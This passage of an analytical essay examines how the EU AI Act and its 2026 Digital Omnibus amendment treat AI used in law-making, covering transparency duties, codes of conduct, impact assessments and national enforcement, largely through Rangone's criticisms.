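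Its first paragraph requires providers to ensure that people know when they are interacting directly with AI. Megale found this wording unclear and wanted a broad reading that would include drafting tools. The European Commission chose a narrow reading, under which people who receive AI text from another person are not interacting with the AI. ChatGPT would therefore have to make clear to the councillor that it is a machine, which he already knows, but this provision would not require anyone to inform his colleagues.

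The second paragraph requires OpenAI to mark the text so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. A clerk could then run the draft through a detector, if enough of the mark survived the councillor's edits, but the Act does not require the clerk to do so.

The fourth paragraph is the most relevant. It requires a deployer, the person or body that uses the system under its own authority, to disclose when text it publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest was generated by AI. Rangone and Megale think this may include laws in official journals. The Commission counts politics and public administration as matters of public interest, but its examples are texts such as news summaries, company reports and storm warnings. Whether the duty covers laws remains open, because a law mainly tells people what to do, although governments publish it so that people know about it. It may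 also be unclear who the deployer is, since the councillor might have used ChatGPT on his own initiative.

No disclosure is necessary if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. In the 2024 chapter, Megale criticised this exception as blind reliance on human oversight. The Commission has since partly addressed his objection. The reviewer must know the subject, examine the substance and at least check the facts. Cursory approval does not count, and the exception no longer applies if AI makes substantive changes after the review. A council vote would not prove that anyone had read the ordinance this carefully.

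Even under the strictest reading, though, the label could come too late. The duty applies to published text, and the Commission does not count text that circulates only within an organisation as published. Unless the council publishes its drafts, a label on the final ordinance would inform residents but would reach councillors only after they had voted. Rangone and Megale do not raise this problem, but it strengthens their case.

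### A parliament and its own software

If a parliament in the EU builds its own open-source tool to group thousands of amendments, the system is again not high-risk and needs no assessment under Article 27. If the tool is a simple sorting program, the duties on general-purpose models do not apply either.

A parliament that builds the tool in-house is still subject to Article 50, because the European Commission counts a public authority that develops an interactive system for its own use as a provider. But its obligations barely apply here. Officials who only see the finished groups do not interact with the system in the Commission's sense, and the groups stay inside the parliament, so there is no published text to label.

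Internal software that extracts and organises information does not have to mark its output as AI-generated, and very short outputs such as single-word labels are also exempt. If the software also writes a summary of each group, it must mark the summary. The Commission treats AI translations as minor alterations, much as the 2025 article does, and does not require a mark on them.

The tool might put 40 amendments into a group labelled "permits", where 39 extend the deadline for applying and one abolishes the permit. A committee that reads only a few of the 39 and rejects the whole group would reject the abolition without debating it. The Act doesn't give whoever proposed that amendment a right to know that software did the grouping, and it doesn't require the parliament to check the result. The parliament's own procedure may offer a remedy.

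This hypothetical case supports the article's argument better than Porto Alegre does, because even the transparency duties barely apply to it. In practice, parliaments may be more careful. According to the 2024 chapter, people review and approve the results of the tools Italy and Brazil have been trying out.

### Limited powers or respect for parliaments

Rangone and Megale take the Act as given and say little about why it omits law-making, but they cite the legal scholar Martin Ebers, who points out that the EU has no general power to harmonise national law on human rights. The EU therefore based the Act mainly on its power to regulate the internal market, and how a parliament drafts its laws seems to have little to do with trade in AI products.

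Limited powers may have made the EU cautious, but they cannot fully explain the omission, because the same legal basis did not stop the EU from listing systems for courts, police forces and benefits offices. A company can sell drafting software across borders just as it sells software for judges.

Respect for parliaments' autonomy may be another reason. The EU treaties oblige the Union to respect its members' constitutional structures, and parliaments usually control their own procedure. The Act does cover courts, which are also independent, but a judge's decision directly affects the people in the case. A bill goes through committees and votes, and a court may later strike it down. The EU's legislators could reasonably have thought these checks were enough.

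Rangone disagrees, arguing that the procedures can hardly catch the unintended effects of AI because of automation bias and people's tendency to accept what confirms their views. The Porto Alegre case supports her only in part. The council did not notice that AI had written the ordinance, but the article does not identify any mistake in the text that the council missed.

### Codes of conduct or national rules

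Rangone would prefer the EU to move first, with guidelines where the Act is unclear and codes of conduct where it leaves a gap. The Act encourages providers and deployers of systems outside the high-risk list to voluntarily accept some of the duties for high-risk systems, through codes with clear objectives and ways to measure progress. A code for law-making could include the fundamental rights assessment that Article 27 does not require in this area. For parliaments, Megale suggests that the Inter-Parliamentary Union, a worldwide organisation of national parliaments, could write the code. The Union published guidelines on AI in parliaments in 2024.

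Rangone ranks national rules and self-regulation second, because countries might adopt different safeguards and the EU's AI Board has no authority to revise them. This is a change from 2023, when she proposed a national law on AI in rule-making.

Rangone's earlier position was stronger. A company may sign a code to reassure customers or a regulator, but a parliament has much less reason to sign one and can ignore it as soon as the majority finds it inconvenient. The code binds members only if the parliament writes it into its rules, and binds ministries only if a law or government decision imposes it. Both steps are forms of the national action that Rangone ranks second.

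Uniform rules matter to firms that sell software in 27 countries, but parliaments already follow different procedures, and it does little harm if one discloses more than another. Rangone and Megale themselves cite the administrative lawyer Oriol Mir for the view that member states can impose extra safeguards on their own authorities. Megale also expects self-regulation to allow case-by-case risk assessment, which he finds lacking in the Act.

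The Commission's 2026 guidelines are an example of the remedy Rangone prefers, but they also show its limits. They define direct interaction in a way that excludes most of the tools she worries about, and guidelines cannot add a duty to the Act because they only interpret it.

Italy passed a national law on AI, Law 132, in September 2025. Public administrations may use AI only to support their decisions, and a person remains solely responsible for the result. Administrations must also ensure that people can find out how the system works and trace its use. These rules are close to Rangone's principles of human control and transparency, and unlike a code, they are binding. But they suit decisions on individual cases better than the making of general rules, and they set no specific duties for consultations or impact assessments. The law also leaves the two houses of parliament to decide how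 their own members and staff may use AI to write laws.

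## How AI should be regulated: her criticism of the Act and its amendment in 2026

Rangone's article with Megale dealt with one gap in the AI Act. Her March 2026 essay in The Regulatory Review, *The Paradoxes of the European Union's AI Regulation*, covers the whole Act and the Commission's plan to amend it. The essay begins with other people's criticisms of the Act, but it is not an attack on it. She reports that experts accuse the EU of regulating AI because it cannot afford to invest in it, that strict duties may discourage experiments, and that slow legislation may be out of date by the time it applies. She does not take a side on the harm to innovation, noting that there are "authoritative opposing views".

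The claim about innovation needs some caution. European technology firms fell behind American ones long before the Act, and its main duties on high-risk systems still do not apply. Firms may hold back in anticipation, though, and Zach Meyers, a specialist in EU technology regulation who also judges the Act by better-regulation standards, thinks they sometimes have. But in *Better Regulation and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), he adds that other factors seem to matter much more than regulation to Europe's weak growth.

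Rangone argues that the EU should keep the limits that protect rights. She criticizes the Act's rigid categories, complicated rules and divided enforcement, as well as the way the Commission went about changing it.

### Limits worth keeping

Rangone defends the limits with an example from schools. Most people like the idea of software that adapts lessons to each child, but few would accept a program that labels their child "slow" for years or guesses what the child is feeling. The Act allows software that adapts teaching to a pupil's results, but treats it as high-risk. It bans systems that infer pupils' emotions. Rangone admits that this blocks some projects that schools outside the EU have tried, but she writes that many Europeans don't think dignity and privacy should be traded for progress.

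The line between banned and high-risk AI in schools is in a sensible place. If software marks an essay wrongly, a teacher can reread the essay, but if it reports that a child was bored on Tuesday, nobody can easily prove otherwise. Meyers objects that treating all AI that evaluates learning as high-risk could keep useful tools out of schools. That is a reason to impose lighter duties on such tools, but it doesn't count against the ban.

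### Rigid categories and a long text

Rangone thinks it will be hard to keep a list of risky uses up to date, and she again mentions AI in law-making as a use that may escape scrutiny. She adds that the EU designed its categories before generative AI. The same language model can plan a lesson or rank job applicants. The Act handles this better than she suggests, because a company that repurposes a general system for a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties. This doesn't solve the problem of uses missing from the list.

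She also complains about the Act's size, saying it has "over 1,000 recitals, articles, and annexes", but the Act of 2024 has only 306 (180 recitals, 113 articles and 13 annexes). She may have counted numbered paragraphs. A count is a poor measure of whether a small company can find out what it must do, and Rangone herself warned in 2023 against measuring regulation by counting words. Her better point is that companies must also read guidelines, codes of practice and technical standards, and that all this material can make the law less certain even though it is meant to clarify it.

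### The case against the Digital Omnibus

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025, less than nine months before most duties on high-risk systems were due to apply. It called the changes simplification, but Rangone argues that several were substantive and that changing the rules so late damages the trust of people who had prepared for them.

One of her examples is registration. Providers that use the Act's exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks must enter their systems in a public EU database, a duty the Commission wanted to drop. Rangone replies that preparatory tools can still affect people's lives. Software that picks out risky taxpayers determines who faces an audit, and an error about where an asylum seeker comes from can affect the asylum decision.

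She also objects to looser rules on sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin. The Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to use such data, exceptionally, to find and correct bias. The Commission wanted to extend this to providers and deployers of all AI systems. Rangone seems to conflate this proposal with another when she fears a move from opt-in to opt-out, with companies relying on vague claims that their data are anonymous. The Commission put its changes to the EU's general data protection law in a separate bill, according to the Weizenbaum Institute's *Structural Challenges of EU Digital Legislation and Targeted Simplification*.

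Her procedural complaint is the closest to her own expertise. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) justifies the lack of an impact assessment on the grounds that the amendments are "technical in nature" and that there were no policy options to compare meaningfully. Palascino (2026) disputes this, arguing that several changes affect basic legal categories and guarantees of rights.

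The Commission received 718 responses to three consultations in spring 2025, 513 to a call for evidence that autumn and 106 from a panel of small firms. But the spring consultations were mainly about AI strategy, cybersecurity and data, and all of them took place before anyone outside the Commission could read the proposal. The Commission estimated savings of €297 million to €433 million, but only stated that it expected no change in the effect on fundamental rights. An assessor like Rangone would want to see the effect on rights assessed as well as the savings.

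### The Ombudsman and the case for speed

Rangone supports her complaint by citing the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU bodies. The support is indirect, because the Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's compliance with 'Better Regulation' rules* (2025) concerns proposals on companies' sustainability duties, migrant smuggling and farm policy. The Commission had skipped the impact assessment and public consultation for each because it considered the matter urgent.

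The Ombudsman found that the Commission's rules did not define urgency, and that the Commission interpreted the word so broadly that its leaders could apply it to almost anything. The Commission kept poor records of the exemptions it granted for urgency, and gave its own departments less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on the sustainability proposal. According to the complainants in the farm case, it published its supporting evidence seven months after the law had passed. The Ombudsman concluded that the failings together amounted to maladministration.

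The Commission then promised to record and explain its exemptions, and to publish the evidence within three months of a proposal. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026) closed the cases that June but expressed little confidence in these promises. The Commission still wanted "political context" to count as a reason for urgency, and it planned to rely on early calls for evidence, which people answer before they know which options the Commission prefers.

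However, a strict definition of urgency would not have affected the AI Omnibus, because the Commission's excuse was that the changes were technical. In April 2026 the Commission announced a category of "targeted initiatives", which aim to make a law work better without significantly altering its objectives. These may be subject to different better-regulation requirements, and the Ombudsman said it was too early to judge them. If the requirements are lighter, the Commission could use the category for its next proposal like the AI Omnibus.

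The Commission had a good reason to hurry. The technical standards were late, and many governments had been slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the Act. If the duties had applied in August 2026, companies would have had to guess how to meet them. The Commission told the Ombudsman in the sustainability case that a slower process would have meant more uncertainty for companies, and the same is true of the amendment to the Act.

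But this only justifies moving the date. The rules on registering exempt systems and using sensitive data did not have to be settled by August. In 2025, the EU passed a short law that only postponed the sustainability rules, then argued about their content. It could have done the same with the AI Act.

### The Omnibus as adopted

Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and the Council approved it on 29 June. The resulting law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), differs from the proposal in several ways.

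| Subject | Proposal of November 2025 | Law of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of high-risk duties | Depends on when standards or other support are ready, with a latest date | 2 December 2027 for the listed uses; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
| Systems that providers consider exempt | No registration | Registration, with less information |
| Sensitive data for correcting bias | Open to all AI systems and models, with safeguards | Open to all, where strictly necessary, with the safeguards for high-risk systems |
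| Staff knowledge of AI | Governments and the Commission encourage it | Firms must support it, but need not guarantee any level |
| Sexual images of real people without consent, and child abuse material | No new ban | Ban on AI systems that make them, from 2 December 2026 |

The fixed dates meet part of Rangone's objection, since companies no longer have to wait for the Commission to declare the standards ready. But the law took effect on 27 July, only six days before the old deadline, so it gave 16 more months to companies that had ignored that deadline after their competitors had already paid to meet it.

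The outcome on registration was mostly what Rangone wanted, but the legislators deleted the short summary of why a provider considers its system exempt. The exemption is one of the most flexible parts of the Act because providers judge their own systems case by case, and outsiders can check those judgements only if they know the reasons. National authorities can still ask for the full assessment, but a taxpayer or journalist who looks at the database will see which exemption the provider claims without the explanation.

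The wider access to sensitive data remained, but with strict conditions. A company must show that other data, including anonymised data, would not be enough to correct the bias. It may not pass the sensitive data on, and must delete it once the bias is corrected. These conditions address Rangone's worry about onward transfers within the AI Act, but not her objection to the wider access itself.

The amendment did not make the Act simpler to read. Rangone counted 30 amended articles and two new ones in the proposal. The final law amends 36 of the Act's articles and adds six new ones and an annex.

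The negotiations also undermine the Commission's claim that there were no options to compare, because Parliament and the Council departed from its proposal on dates, registration and staff training. An impact assessment could have compared these alternatives, and no later amendment could answer the objection that none was done.

### How well the EU assessed the original Act

The original Act did have an impact assessment, though it took two attempts. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board (2021), which checks the Commission's assessments much as Rangone's board does in Italy, rejected the first draft in December 2020. It asked why the Commission had chosen to ban those four practices and how anyone could reliably identify high risks. It also asked how a changing list of high-risk products could be compatible with legal certainty, which is still the hardest question for Rangone's own position.

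The second draft passed, but the Board could not see where the cost figures came from. The estimates were €6,000 to €7,000 per application at the start to meet the requirements, plus up to €7,500 to verify compliance. The draft gave no figure for the benefits. According to the draft, the EU would need five full-time staff. By 2025 the Commission estimated that the AI Office, its department for enforcing the Act, would need 53 for the new tasks in the Omnibus alone.

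This assessment could not have covered the duties on general-purpose models, because the European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) dates from April of that year, 19 months before ChatGPT appeared. Meyers writes that the legislators added these duties in their final negotiations, though Parliament had already voted for a version of them in June 2023. In either case, the rules on the most powerful models were prepared much less thoroughly than the rest of the Act.

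Parliament and the Council did something similar in 2026, when they added the ban on sexual images and moved machinery to separate safety rules. Rangone criticises only the Commission, but a demand for evidence before amendment should apply to Parliament and the Council too. How much evidence they need depends on the change. They don't need a long study to establish that fake nude images harm people, but an assessment would have helped them decide which safeguards a developer of open-source image software should have to build in.

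### Flexible rules and predictable rules

Rangone wants risk assessed case by case, so that the law can cover uses nobody foresaw. She also wants stable rules, which conflicts with the first aim. A firm that plans to build tutoring software needs to know before it invests whether heavy duties will apply. It can check a list of the uses that carry those duties, whereas an assessment of the finished product would come after it has invested.

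Meyers (2024) helps to narrow the conflict. In *Implementing the AI Act*, he praises duties that set a broad outcome, such as "appropriate" accuracy, because the standard can rise as technology improves and firms can anticipate this. He worries about the Commission's power to declare new uses high-risk, because a product could be lightly regulated when a company designs it and tightly regulated a year later. He wants the Commission to use this power cautiously and explain its plans in advance.

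Rangone fears the opposite mistake, that risky uses will stay off the list. Both could accept a list that grows, provided that each addition comes with evidence, a real consultation and long notice. But a harmful use would continue while the EU followed the procedure. That delay seems acceptable for software that sorts consultation replies, but much less so for software that decides who gets benefits. So the length of the procedure should depend on the harm, which is an ordinary application of proportionality, the principle that a rule should burden people no more than its aim requires.

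Rangone and Meyers would probably disagree more about whom to consult. Meyers complained that the AI Office had invited nearly a thousand participants to help draft a code of practice for general-purpose models in a few months, and later complained that civil society had too much say in it. Rangone's work on consultations started from the problem that well-organised firms already dominate them. Firms know best what compliance costs, but they have little reason to volunteer what they know about the risks.

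### Who enforces the Act

Rangone thinks the Act's success will depend more on how authorities apply it than on its text. Each country appoints market surveillance authorities to check systems and punish violations. It also appoints notifying authorities, which approve and monitor the bodies that test systems before sale. Rangone mistakenly describes the notifying authorities as doing the testing themselves.

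She reports that Italy, Spain and Ireland rely on authorities under government influence, and that the Commission has criticised Italy for this. Lithuania, Cyprus, Slovenia, Latvia and Luxembourg chose independent bodies, but some specialise in telecommunications and others in data or consumer protection. She expects them to interpret the same provision differently, as national authorities did with the EU's data protection law.

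Meyers has the same worry. In 2024 he suggested that countries could give enforcement to a single authority, as Spain planned to do. But Spain is on Rangone's list of countries where the government has influence, so enforcement can be consistent without being independent. Independence matters most when the government itself uses the AI, because an agency that answers to ministers may have to investigate the software a ministry uses to decide on benefits.

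Rangone also warns against "gold-plating", where countries add requirements when they turn an EU directive into national law. The Act is a regulation, which applies directly, so this risk is smaller than she suggests, although countries can still pass additional laws.

The Omnibus centralises some enforcement. The AI Office is now solely responsible for supervising most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. It can inspect companies and fine them. This should prevent 27 different interpretations of the rules for a chatbot like ChatGPT. The change makes little difference to the benefits software, because a public authority that only uses a system remains under national supervision.

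Rangone continues this work as director of SUSTAIN-AI-REG, a Jean Monnet Centre of Excellence on sustainable AI for regulation. At the centre she returns to public bodies' use of AI to regulate, an area the Omnibus barely changed. The legislators amended many articles but did not change the list of high-risk uses.
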